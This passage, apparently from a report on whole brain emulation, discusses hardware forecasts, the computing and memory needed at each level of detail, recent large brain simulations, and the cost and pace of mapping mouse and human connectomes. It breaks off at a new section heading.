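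The price forecasts did better. The 1989 article implied that a supercomputer would reach 10 trillion instructions a second shortly after 2009. Several had passed that speed by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached it by linking 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million. A gaming graphics card with a peak speed of about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second now costs a few thousand dollars. The card reaches that peak only on certain kinds of work, so it doesn't quite fulfil the 1998 forecast, but it comes close several years early.

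Moravec expected robots to create much of the demand. Factories would buy the first general-purpose models. Households would start buying once prices fell below that of a small car, and independent programmers would write software for cooking, cleaning and weeding. He also thought robotics would make the fastest progress on the hardest problems. The user of an ordinary computer can do the seeing and handling, but a robot has to do both itself, so each technical improvement makes it a better product. In 1998 he hoped robotics would eventually outgrow the whole information industry of the time.

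Hanson reached a similar order from economics. In a 1994 essay, he supposed that AI is very hard to design. In that case, ordinary growth and technical progress produce computers with the brain's power well before anyone can program them to think like people. A good enough model of small brain units also comes after the computers. In a 2010 interview, he said that computers and sensors might need only a couple of decades, and that modelling was the uncertain part.

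Both forecasts depend on chip makers spreading their costs over millions of customers. Moravec noted that a new chip factory cost about a billion dollars by the mid-1990s. A scientist who buys one of the chips pays only the retail price. Emulation researchers could never have paid for such factories themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that there are more than 5,000 emulation researchers worldwide, even counting people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

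Scanning and modelling have no comparable market. Most hospitals and factories have little use for a microscope that can image every synapse in a brain, and correct equations for a synapse have even fewer buyers. Health funders and drug companies pay for some of this work, but implant makers can sell devices that record far less than an emulation needs.

Hanson expects there to be a buyer eventually. Uploads would be productive workers, so investors could make a great deal of money by creating them. But that money would come only at the end, so it would do little to fund the decades of research beforehand unless investors were unusually patient.

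### What chip buyers pay for now

NVIDIA's accounts provide a test of the claim about markets. The company designed its graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games, and they later became the standard chips for AI. The breakdown below comes from its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* and covers the financial year that ended in January 2026.

| Market | Revenue, year to January 2025 | Revenue, year to January 2026 | Share of latest year |
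|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | $115.2 billion | $193.7 billion | 89.7% |
| Gaming | $11.4 billion | $16.0 billion | 7.4% |
| Professional visualisation | $1.9 billion | $3.2 billion | 1.5% |
| Automotive | $1.7 billion | $2.3 billion | 1.1% |
| Other | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion | 0.3% |

Data centres brought in 12 times as much as gaming and more than 80 times as much as cars. The table has no separate line for robots, and later accounts are even less detailed. NVIDIA (2026) groups PCs, games consoles, workstations, robots, cars and some mobile-network equipment in one category called Edge Computing.

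The gap has widened since January. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, puts everything else at about $8.2 billion, or 7 per cent. NVIDIA's *Q227 Revenue by Market Platform Slides* list revenue of $3.5 billion in the quarter to April 2024 for the products now called Edge Computing, so sales in these older markets have more than doubled. Data-centre sales rose nearly fivefold over the same period.

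These are one company's accounts, and they leave out most phones, whose processors come from other firms. They also understate the role of robots and cars, because some customers use data centres to develop software for them. Moravec anticipated this in 1998, when he imagined big factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, training a program once so that the maker could copy it into every robot sold. Even so, the money for the chips does not yet come from robots. The early authors correctly expected other markets to pay for computing on a huge scale, but they were largely wrong about which ones.

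The change in customers helps emulation in some ways, because AI companies are paying to improve the parts of the machine that brain simulations most need. A gaming card works mostly alone, whereas an AI data centre links thousands of processors and needs a lot of memory and fast connections between them. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain, ahead of processing power. NVIDIA's networking revenue rose 142 per cent in the year to January, to $31.4 billion, while its data-centre processor revenue rose 59 per cent.

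But emulation researchers have to compete with those companies for the same equipment. NVIDIA's gross margin is about 75 per cent, which means customers pay roughly four times what its products cost to supply. Mass production lowers the cost of making a chip, but researchers benefit only if the price falls too. Strong demand from AI could therefore delay when an emulation project can afford its machine, even as the chips improve.

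AI has also disrupted Hanson's scenario. He expected uploads to be valuable because nobody would have worked out how to make computers do human work directly. The customers now filling data centres are betting that AI can do that work. If they are right, the computers needed for emulation will arrive sooner, but investors who can buy AI labour will have less reason to fund uploaded workers.

### Whether the cheap chips suit brains

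This argument assumes that chips built for games or AI also run brain models well, which may not be true. At each step of a simulation, the processor fetches a neuron's state from memory, does a little arithmetic and writes the result back, so it can easily spend more time waiting for data than calculating.

*Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019) estimated the size of this problem for three kinds of neuron model on a high-performance processor, with as many neurons as its memory could hold. All three models used more than 90 per cent of the available memory bandwidth well before the whole processor was in use. At that point, faster arithmetic wouldn't speed up the simulation.

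GPUs are also poorly suited to the brain's irregular wiring, because they are fastest when many cores do the same thing to neatly arranged data. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) uses the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Most of the neurons have a modest number of connections, but one receives input from more than 10,000 others.

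The team, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, fitted the whole fly network onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are neuromorphic, or brain-like. Each chip has many small cores, each with its own memory beside it. A core sends a message only when one of its simulated neurons fires, so silent neurons add very little work. The team stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar, and a few hundred neurons became active. They then compared this activity with that in conventional simulations of the same experiment. The chips ran orders of magnitude faster than the conventional simulations, and their advantage grew as fewer neurons fired.

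The fly model is much simpler than a fly's brain. Every neuron follows the same two equations, every signal takes 1.8 milliseconds to arrive, and connection strengths never change, so the model can't learn. But the result shows that the chips can run real wiring quickly, which had been in doubt. IBM's earlier TrueNorth chip held a million neurons but allowed each one only 256 inputs, far too few for the fly's most connected neurons.

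Scaling up from the fly by number of neurons suggests that a human brain would need about 7 million Loihi 2 chips. Scaling by number of synapses suggests about 24 million chips if a brain has 100 trillion synapses, and ten times as many chips on the higher synapse count that Wang and colleagues use. More realistic neuron models would raise these numbers, and better chips would lower them.

It is unclear who would buy millions of neuromorphic chips. The argument from other markets depends on gamers and AI companies wanting the same chips as brain modellers. Intel has offered Loihi 2 mainly to researchers, and the European Union's Human Brain Project funded the SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS machines as tools for brain simulation. If an emulation can run only on hardware like this, the hardware would lack large outside customers and, like brain scanning, would need a sponsor.

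Moravec had personal reasons to distrust specialised hardware. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical trying to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with a grid of 4,096 small processors. He tried half a dozen arrangements, but delays in moving data between processors held the program to about 40 million instructions a second. His desktop workstation ran 20 million, so two workstations would have done as well for far less money. In his experience, specialised machines took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers could do the same work more cheaply.

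Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the 1998 exchange, thought this pattern might not always hold. When general processors take over one specialised task, engineers find a harder one that needs special circuits again. He recommended reprogrammable chips, which could be rewired for a new task and were already sold for many other purposes. GPUs also went from a specialised product to a general one, and a brain-like chip could do the same if it had a commercial use, such as in robots that have to run all day on a battery.

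Emulation may not have to wait for specialized hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single GPU can simulate an entire insect-scale nervous system, and that large GPU clusters have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, although with simplified biology. Aimone, a member of the Sandia team, calls simulations on the scale of a whole connectome "intractable on conventional hardware" in slides, which is too strong for insects. So far the evidence suggests that ordinary chips run brain models inefficiently, but not that they are unable to run them.

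The waste is mainly electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large GPU cluster draws millions. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) cites work in which SpiNNaker simulated a small piece of cortex in real time and used less energy than conventional supercomputers. Such savings are essential for a model that must fit inside a robot or a patient, but they matter less for the first emulation, which could run in a data centre if someone paid for the electricity.

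### When faster chips stop mattering

If the hardware-first view is right, the date of emulation will depend on scanning or modelling, not chips, once some project can afford a good enough machine. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that research on brain models is already in this position, and says it mainly needs more and better experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

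Computers could still be ready first even if estimates of how much computing a brain needs are far too low. Suppose modelling takes another thirty years, and the computing that a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years. That is fifteen doublings, or a factor of about 33,000. If someone believes a brain-sized computer is affordable today, their estimate of the computing required could be too low by that factor, and computing would still be ready before modelling. If doubling takes four years instead, the margin falls to a factor of about 180. The case is therefore strong for models that track individual neurons, but much weaker if an emulation needs the chemistry inside each cell or if progress in chips slows sharply.

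Better chips could still bring the date forward indirectly. Software that traces neurons through microscope images runs on the same GPUs as other AI, so cheaper computing also makes scanning cheaper. How much this helps depends on what is holding the research back. Hanson raised this question in 1998, when Moravec argued that progress in AI followed the speed of researchers' computers. Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge, and Hanson saw no reason why faster computers should speed up work on those at the same rate. Tracing neurons resembles Moravec's examples, but working out how strongly a synapse acts when nobody has measured it is closer to the problems limited by knowledge.

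The two kinds of problem also receive very unequal amounts of money. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* uses $100 billion as a benchmark budget for mapping the wiring of one human brain. NVIDIA's sales between late July and late October totaled more than that.

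## How much computing an emulation needs, and whether it exists

Whether fast enough computers already exist depends mostly on how much detail an emulation has to include. A supercomputer from 2008 was fast enough to run a human brain in real time according to the least demanding published estimate, but even planned machines fall far short of the most demanding one. Engineers measure the speed of large computers in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, where one operation is roughly an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ of these operations a second, and an exaflop is 10¹⁸.

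### Requirements by level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the speed needed at each level of their scale by multiplying the number of things the model tracks by the number of operations needed to update each one and the number of updates needed per second. They extended past trends in computing to estimate the year when $1 million would buy that speed. In each range below, the earlier year follows the trend in supercomputers, and the later year follows the slower trend in ordinary computers. The last column applies their adjustment for a project that spends $1 billion.

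| Level | Speed (FLOPS) | Memory (terabytes) | Year for $1 million | Year for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008–2023 | Already possible in 2008 |
| 4: single neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 |
| 5: voltages and currents within neurons | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 |
| 6: chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044–2087 | 2033–2068 |
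| 7: proteins | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 2048–2093 | 2037–2074 |
| 8: states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2052–2100 | 2041–2081 |
| 9: positions of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 2063–2119 | 2052–2100 |
| 10: single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111–2201 | 2100–2182 |

These figures are rough. The factors listed for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total, but a tenfold error moves the date by only about five years on the trends Sandberg and Bostrom used.

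The slower trend has been more accurate so far. It implied that $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2023, while the supercomputer trend implied 2008. The American supercomputer Frontier passed that speed in 2022, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a leading supercomputer at $600 million. If the slower trend continues, $1 billion will buy enough speed for level 5 in 2049 and for level 6 in 2068.

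Zanichelli and colleagues still quote a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS, which runs from level 3 to level 9. Seventeen years of faster computers haven't narrowed it, because the uncertainty is about biology. If the chemistry inside a synapse affects behaviour in ways that a simple equation can't capture, the model has to include it, and the computing requirement rises by a factor of thousands or more. To find out how much detail researchers can safely drop, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested comparing small models run at several levels of detail, but this requires a trustworthy detailed model to start from.

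Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic to simulate a brain atom by atom. Such simulations usually cover billionths of a second or less, and at most a few millionths, while an ion channel can take thousandths of a second to open. They expect atomic simulations to help mainly by supplying measurements for simpler models.

### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues work out two examples within the range by counting operations, a method from a 2014 paper by Skocik and Long. The simpler example uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. Each neuron stores one number, its voltage, which rises with incoming signals and gradually leaks away. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Updating a neuron takes about four operations. Each synapse produces a signal that rises and fades after a spike, and updating that signal takes about six operations (four multiplications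 and two additions). The model updates every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second.

For a human brain with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the sum is:

neurons: 86 billion × 4 operations × 10,000 updates per second ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁵

synapses: 100 trillion × 6 operations × 10,000 updates per second = 6 × 10¹⁸

total ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, or 6 exaflops

Synapses account for more than 99.9 per cent of the computation. A mouse has about 70 million neurons and, by Sandberg and Bostrom's figure, 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a human, so the same calculation gives 6 petaflops for a mouse. Synapse counts are uncertain, and Sandberg and Bostrom's higher figure of 10¹⁵ for a human would make both the human and mouse estimates ten times larger.

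The second example divides each neuron into five compartments and tracks the ion channels in each one, using equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Its synapses also briefly weaken or strengthen with use. If each compartment takes 1,000 operations per millisecond and each synapse update takes 20 operations, emulating a human brain requires about 20 exaflops and emulating a mouse brain about 20 petaflops.

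Memory is easier to estimate. A simple synapse needs two changing numbers, a strength and the address of the neuron it connects to. At four bytes each, 100 trillion synapses take 1,600 terabytes, and a mouse's synapses take 1.6 terabytes.

### The machines of late 2026

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by a standard test of 64-bit arithmetic. LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, took first place in June, and the top ten was unchanged in November (TOP500, 2026).

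AI data centres are much larger, but their owners don't usually enter them in the ranking. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI also measures a site's computing power by the number of H100s that would match it. An H100 is an NVIDIA chip capable of about a petaflop of 16-bit arithmetic. The record for one site was equivalent to 300,000 H100s in June 2025 and has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, it would reach about 1.5 million by November 2026.

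| Machine | Speed | Memory | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.2 exaflops (64-bit) | 13,000 terabytes | 42 megawatts | Not known |
| El Capitan, US | 1.8 exaflops (64-bit) | 5,400 terabytes | 30 megawatts | About $600 million is typical |
| Largest AI data centre | About 1,500 exaflops (16-bit, estimated) | Roughly 100,000 terabytes | About 1,000 megawatts | Tens of billions of dollars |

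The simple mouse model would fit in the memory of twenty H100s, whose combined peak speed is more than three times what it needs. The simple human model fits in the memory of either supercomputer. It needs about three times LineShine's 64-bit speed, but brain models can probably use less precise arithmetic, and El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops on TOP500's mixed-precision test. The largest AI data centre has a theoretical speed about 250 times what the simple human model needs.

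Memory traffic is a tighter limit than arithmetic. In the simple human model, the computer must read and write two numbers for every synapse 10,000 times a second, which comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. LineShine's fastest memory can move about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ bytes a second, so the model would run roughly 90 times slower than a brain even if the arithmetic took no time.

Programmers can avoid most of this traffic by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, the synapses need 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the whole human model needs about 4 petaflops instead of 6 exaflops. This method saves little computation for detailed neurons, because their ion channels change all the time. In the five-compartment example, the neurons alone need about 0.4 exaflops however rarely they fire.

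Neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2 already work this way. Hala Point, an Intel machine at Sandia National Laboratories, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, about as many synapses as a mouse brain has by the count used here.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected speed to be a more serious problem than memory. Since then, chip makers have increased processing speed much faster than the rate at which chips can move data. Zanichelli and colleagues cite studies showing that peak processing speed has grown threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. At these rates, processing speed grows 243-fold in ten years, while the bandwidth of the links grows only about fivefold. A forecast based on FLOPS alone will therefore overstate the case that hardware will be ready first.

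### The largest simulations so far

In 2009, a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, with about 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. It ran roughly 100 times slower than a real brain. Henry Markram, who led a rival project to model a small piece of rat cortex in detail, accused IBM of misleading the public. He objected that the simulated neurons were points, without the branches and ion channels of real ones. The model matched a cat's cortex only in its number of neurons and synapses, and nobody had measured how the neurons in any particular cat were connected.

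Simulations have since reached the number of neurons in a human brain.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | 1 billion | 10 trillion | Blue Gene supercomputer |
| Fudan University group, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes of LineShine |

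The Fudan group built its model from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans and compared the model's output with signals from the same kind of scanner. Those signals follow blood flow, which changes over seconds and reflects the combined activity of large numbers of neurons. A good match is therefore weak evidence that the individual neurons behave correctly. The model also has only about half as many synapses as the human brain is usually estimated to have.

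The simulation on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the Fudan model, but its neurons are biophysical, with much more internal detail. It covers only the cortex, which leaves out most of a mouse's neurons. Nobody has mapped all the synapses in a mouse's cortex, so the simulation's wiring can't be a copy of any real animal's. It reached an estimated 7.3 petaflops, less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's score in the TOP500 test.

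JUPITER, a German supercomputer that runs at 1 exaflop, is a natural candidate for work on this scale. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) deals with how to build the network across the machine's processors, which has to happen before any such run. Solving this problem would allow larger networks, but it would not make them more like a brain.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these simulations, which ran on LineShine. The simulation has as many neurons and synapses as a human brain, so it's the best available test of both the hardware and the claim that size is enough.

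The program scaled well, running the same model almost four times as fast on four times as many nodes. It sustained 24.4 petaflops, but that is only about 1 per cent of the nodes' peak performance, partly because spikes make very small messages. The messages averaged 357 bytes, while the network works best with packets of several thousand, so sending each one separately would use only about 4 per cent of the network's capacity. Feng and colleagues therefore bundled messages that were going the same way. They also used the natural delay before a spike reaches its target to send messages early, while the processors were busy with other work.

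The sustained speed is higher than the 4 petaflops counted above for a model that updates synapses only when spikes arrive. The main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues don't report how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so the speed doesn't show that CerebroSim kept pace with a living brain.

CerebroSim is a very crude copy of a brain. The team divided the brain into about 20,000 blocks and used MRI data to estimate how likely neurons in one block were to connect to neurons in another. A typical block of cortex holds nearly 900,000 neurons. Even if every pair of blocks had its own measured value, there would be about 400 million values for 100 trillion synapses, or one for every 250,000 synapses. The program filled in the rest at random, including the strength of each synapse and the delay before its signal arrived.

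The synapses also never change, so the model can't learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. IBM's simulation included synapses that learned 17 years earlier, on a far slower machine, so computing power alone doesn't explain the omission.

Random wiring also reduces the memory a simulation needs, because a program can regenerate each synapse from a short seed when needed instead of storing it. In a test on part of the model, this cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original, compared with 65 per cent for the team's best method that still stored every synapse. An emulation couldn't use this method, because a particular person's synapses aren't randomly generated. It would have to store them all and rewrite them as the person learned. LineShine has enough memory for that at level 4,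 but the simulation alone doesn't demonstrate it.

Feng and colleagues showed the model's activity in normal and epileptic states for 5,638 of 86 billion neurons and described the differences. They acknowledged a mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain scans, and named the shortage of detailed recordings as a key obstacle. A model like this may still be useful for studying epilepsy, but it contains nothing from any one person's memories.

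### What today's machines can and can't run

The results above seem to conflict with Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues' second example tracks ion channels, which puts it at level 5, and needs about 20 exaflops. The roadmap's estimate for level 5 is 10²² FLOPS, 500 times as much. Most of the difference comes from how finely each model divides a neuron. The roadmap allows for 10¹⁵ compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron, while the 2025 example uses five per neuron.

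Zanichelli and colleagues report the view that two to five compartments are often enough to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its cell body, but also say that highly detailed models could need hundreds. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to what an emulation needs. With 300 compartments per neuron and the same assumptions as before, emulating a human brain would need about 50 exaflops.

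| Human brain model | Speed needed (FLOPS) | Compared with LineShine | Compared with the largest AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4, roadmap | 10¹⁸ | Half its speed | 1,500 times less |
| Level 5, five compartments | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 9 times more | 75 times less |
| Level 5, 300 compartments | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 20 times more | 30 times less |
| Level 5, 10,000 compartments | 10²² | 4,500 times more | 7 times more |
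| Level 6 | 10²⁵ | 4.5 million times more | 7,000 times more |
| Level 9 | 10³⁰ | 450 billion times more | 700 million times more |

These comparisons use LineShine's 64-bit speed and the AI data centre's 16-bit peak. If a brain model reached only 1 per cent of peak speed, as CerebroSim did on LineShine, the AI data centre could still run level 4 faster than real time. It would run the five-compartment model at about three quarters of real-time speed and the 300-compartment model at about a third, which is fast enough for anything except a prosthesis.

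Running an emulation slowly helps less at the more detailed levels. At a hundredth of normal speed, a level 5 model with 10,000 compartments per neuron would need 10²⁰ FLOPS, which is within the data centre's peak. A level 6 model would still need about 70 times that peak. It would also need a million terabytes of memory, roughly ten times what the data centre has, and slowing the model down doesn't reduce that.

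Companies could build larger data centres, but not large enough for level 6 without much better chips. At the largest site's present efficiency, running level 6 in real time would take about 7,000 gigawatts, roughly twice the world's average electricity generation. Better algorithms might help more. If researchers found that a few equations could replace most of a cell's chemistry in the model, the computing needed for level 6 might fall to roughly that of level 5.

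None of these figures include the computing needed to fit the model to measurements. This has to be done before anyone can run an emulation, and it may mean running the model many times with different settings. Zanichelli and colleagues left it out because nobody has reliable estimates of it. A thousand trial runs take a thousand times as much computing as one, so a machine that can run a finished model may be too slow or too expensive to produce it.

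Small animals can show whether a lack of computing power is holding emulation back today. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the computing requirement to scale roughly with the number of synapses. The worm *C. elegans* has about 7,000 synapses, so if we scale down the human figures, a level 6 model of it would need less than a tenth of a petaflop, which is within reach of a single modern GPU. A level 8 model, which tracks the states of protein complexes, would need about 7 petaflops, and LineShine could run hundreds of them. Yet nobody has emulated the worm, so if an emulation needs no more detail than level 8, researchers lack the data and knowledge to build one rather than the computing power.

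The worm result can't settle the question for humans, because simulating a human brain at the same level of detail takes about 100 billion times more computing. At level 4, the hardware-first view is already right about computing, because the machines exist and neither scanning nor modelling is ready. The same is probably true at level 5 if a few hundred compartments per neuron are enough, though only for someone with access to one of the largest AI data centres. If each neuron needs 10,000 compartments, the hardware is close, and on the slower trend it would come within a $1 billion budget around 2049. From level 6 upwards, computing could easily be the last requirement to be met. Most of the answers in the 2007 Oxford workshop's poll fell between levels 4 and 6, so the experts' range runs from models that computers can already handle to models that may have to wait until the second half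 of the century.

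## Whether brains can be scanned in time

Computers fast enough to run a simple model of a human brain already exist, but nobody has a scan to run on them. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. People who expect medicine to be ready first think health research will close that gap, while those who expect hardware first think it will remain after the computers are ready.

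Scanning a preserved brain has a large advantage over recording from a living one because a laboratory can slice, swell and image fixed tissue for years, on as many instruments as it can afford, without keeping anything alive. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore call mapping a mammal's brain technically challenging but not fundamentally limited, whereas recording every neuron in a living mammal seems to run into physical limits.

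### From a preserved brain to traced neurons

An ordinary light microscope can't show anything smaller than about 200 nanometres, and many of the structures that matter in a neuron are ten or twenty times smaller. Electron microscopes can show them because electrons have much shorter wavelengths than light. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways laboratories use them. Some laboratories cut the stained brain into sections a thousandth as thick as a hair, collect the sections on tape, and image them one by one. Others scan the exposed face of a solid block, shave off the top layer, and scan again. In both methods the layers must be thin, or branches that pass above and below each other would blur together.

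The software that traces neurons through these images learned to recognise cell membranes from examples that people marked by hand. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and human proofreaders scroll through the images to correct these errors.

Electron microscope images show a synapse's position and size, but because they are grey, they show very little about which receptors it has.

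Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that light can resolve it. Technicians infuse the brain with a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, and the polymer swells and stretches the tissue with it. The resolution then improves in proportion:

effective resolution = microscope's resolution ÷ expansion factor

A method called LICONN swells mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction, so a detail 20 nanometres across in the brain appears about 320 nanometres across under the microscope. Technicians can also label particular proteins with fluorescent antibodies, and one group has mapped more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain this way.

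The drawback of expansion is bulk, because enlarging tissue 16-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by about 4,100. A mouse brain would swell to two litres and a human brain to about five cubic metres. Nobody has tried expansion on anything close to a whole human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues list uneven swelling and differences between batches as unsolved problems.

X-rays are a third option and can pass through much thicker pieces of tissue. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of X-ray facilities in Asia and the Pacific, has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that rate, a single facility could scan a human brain in a little over two years. But its target resolution is 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show individual synapses. Other researchers have resolved synapses with X-rays, but only in small samples.

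### From a worm to a cubic millimetre

The first complete wiring diagram, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years and appeared in 1986. It combined sections from several worms. Progress since then has been fast, as the table shows. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Map | Volume | Neurons | Synapses | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | Whole animal, about 0.002 mm³ | 300 | About 5,000 | All by hand |
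| Part of a fly brain, 2020 | About half the central brain | 22,000 | 20 million | 50–100 person-years |
| Fly brain (FlyWire), 2024 | 0.04 mm³ | 140,000 | 50 million | 33 person-years |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord, 2025 | 0.054 mm³ | 166,000 | Not listed | Complete |
| Human cortex, 2024 | 1 mm³ | 16,000 cells identified | 150 million | 104 neurons |
| Mouse cortex (MICrONS), 2025 | 1 mm³ | 120,000 | 523 million | About 1,700 axons by January 2025 |

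FlyWire began with 21 million electron microscope images taken by Davi Bock's laboratory, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). When the laboratory finished imaging in 2018, tracing a neuron took a person 11.2 hours on average. Better software cut that to 19 minutes in a few years. According to the McGovern Institute, the whole effort took hundreds of scientists six years, with help from volunteers around the world.

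The newer fly map adds the nerve cord, roughly a fly's equivalent of the spinal cord. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes the map as a seamless one of every neuron in one male's brain and cord. This matters for emulation because earlier researchers had mapped brains and cords in different flies and couldn't follow a neuron from brain to cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented the map in September as joint work by Google, Janelia and other partners, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Another project has imaged the brain and cord of a female.

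For each of the two mammal maps, a microscope has imaged a whole cubic millimetre and software has traced the neurons, but people have checked only a small part of the tracing. Mouse neurons are long and heavily branched, and Schons says one can take 40 hours or more to proofread. Reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on small animals, but proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron.

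### The price of a mouse

A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, and the largest finished scan covers about one cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent of it. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme of 11 projects over five years. Two aim to map pieces of up to ten cubic millimetres each, or about 2 per cent of the brain. The programme is meant to prepare for a complete mouse map by 2033.

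Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimated the cost and time of mapping the whole brain with 2023 methods. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost $7–21 billion and take about 100,000 person-years. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* rounds the total to 15 years and $10 billion.

Two inventions have since changed the estimate for the largest item, human proofreading. Google Research released PATHFINDER in May 2025, having trained it to recognise the shapes of real neurons using thousands that people had already checked. When tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores whether the result has plausible branches, curves and proportions, and rejects it if not. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, which would reduce Wellcome's estimate to about 1,250 person-years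 and $90–260 million. Schons also gives a speed of 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that is the output of one human proofreader, a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years, which is three times as many but still a small fraction of Wellcome's original figure.

The other invention is the protein barcode. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes a version called PRISM from E11 Bio, a non-profit funded by philanthropy. Viruses carry genes for 18 proteins into a living mouse's brain, and each neuron makes a random subset of them, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations. After the mouse dies, technicians expand the tissue and stain for each protein in turn. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same neuron, even if the software lost the branch between them. In a test on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse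 hippocampus, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than a single colour did.

Payne also expects expansion microscopy to cost a tenth as much as electron microscopy, and more efficient software to make automatic tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper. The table applies these claims and PATHFINDER's saving to the Wellcome estimate.

| Stage | With 2023 methods | If the newer methods deliver |
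|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $20–30 million |
| Aligning and tracing by computer | $800 million | $8–80 million |
| Human proofreading | $7–21 billion | $90–260 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $120–370 million |

Nobody has run these methods together on a large piece of brain, so the costs in the last column are hopeful estimates. Keeping the electron microscopes would raise the total to about $300–640 million. Schons gives a similar range, estimating that the first mouse would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, because the microscopes would already be paid for.

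The table leaves out storage. An image of a whole mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels (three-dimensional pixels) measuring ten nanometres a side, which take up 500 petabytes at one byte each or an exabyte at two. Payne says that keeping the raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so laboratories may have to trace neurons as the images arrive and then compress or discard them. Software can already shrink electron microscope images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing. Discarding the images is riskier, because the brain no longer exists to be scanned again if the tracing is wrong.

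Forecasts for the first scan of a whole mouse brain differ by a decade or more. Payne predicted in December 2024 that it could happen within five years if barcode diversity and imaged volume each grew about tenfold a year. Going from the PRISM test to a whole brain requires a 50,000-fold increase in volume, which would take almost five consecutive years of tenfold growth. The McGovern Institute reported this year that researchers expect it to take another 10 to 15 years. Wellcome's 2023 study also set a goal of 10 to 15 years, so on the more cautious estimate, the scan is still as far away as it was in 2023.

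### From mouse to human

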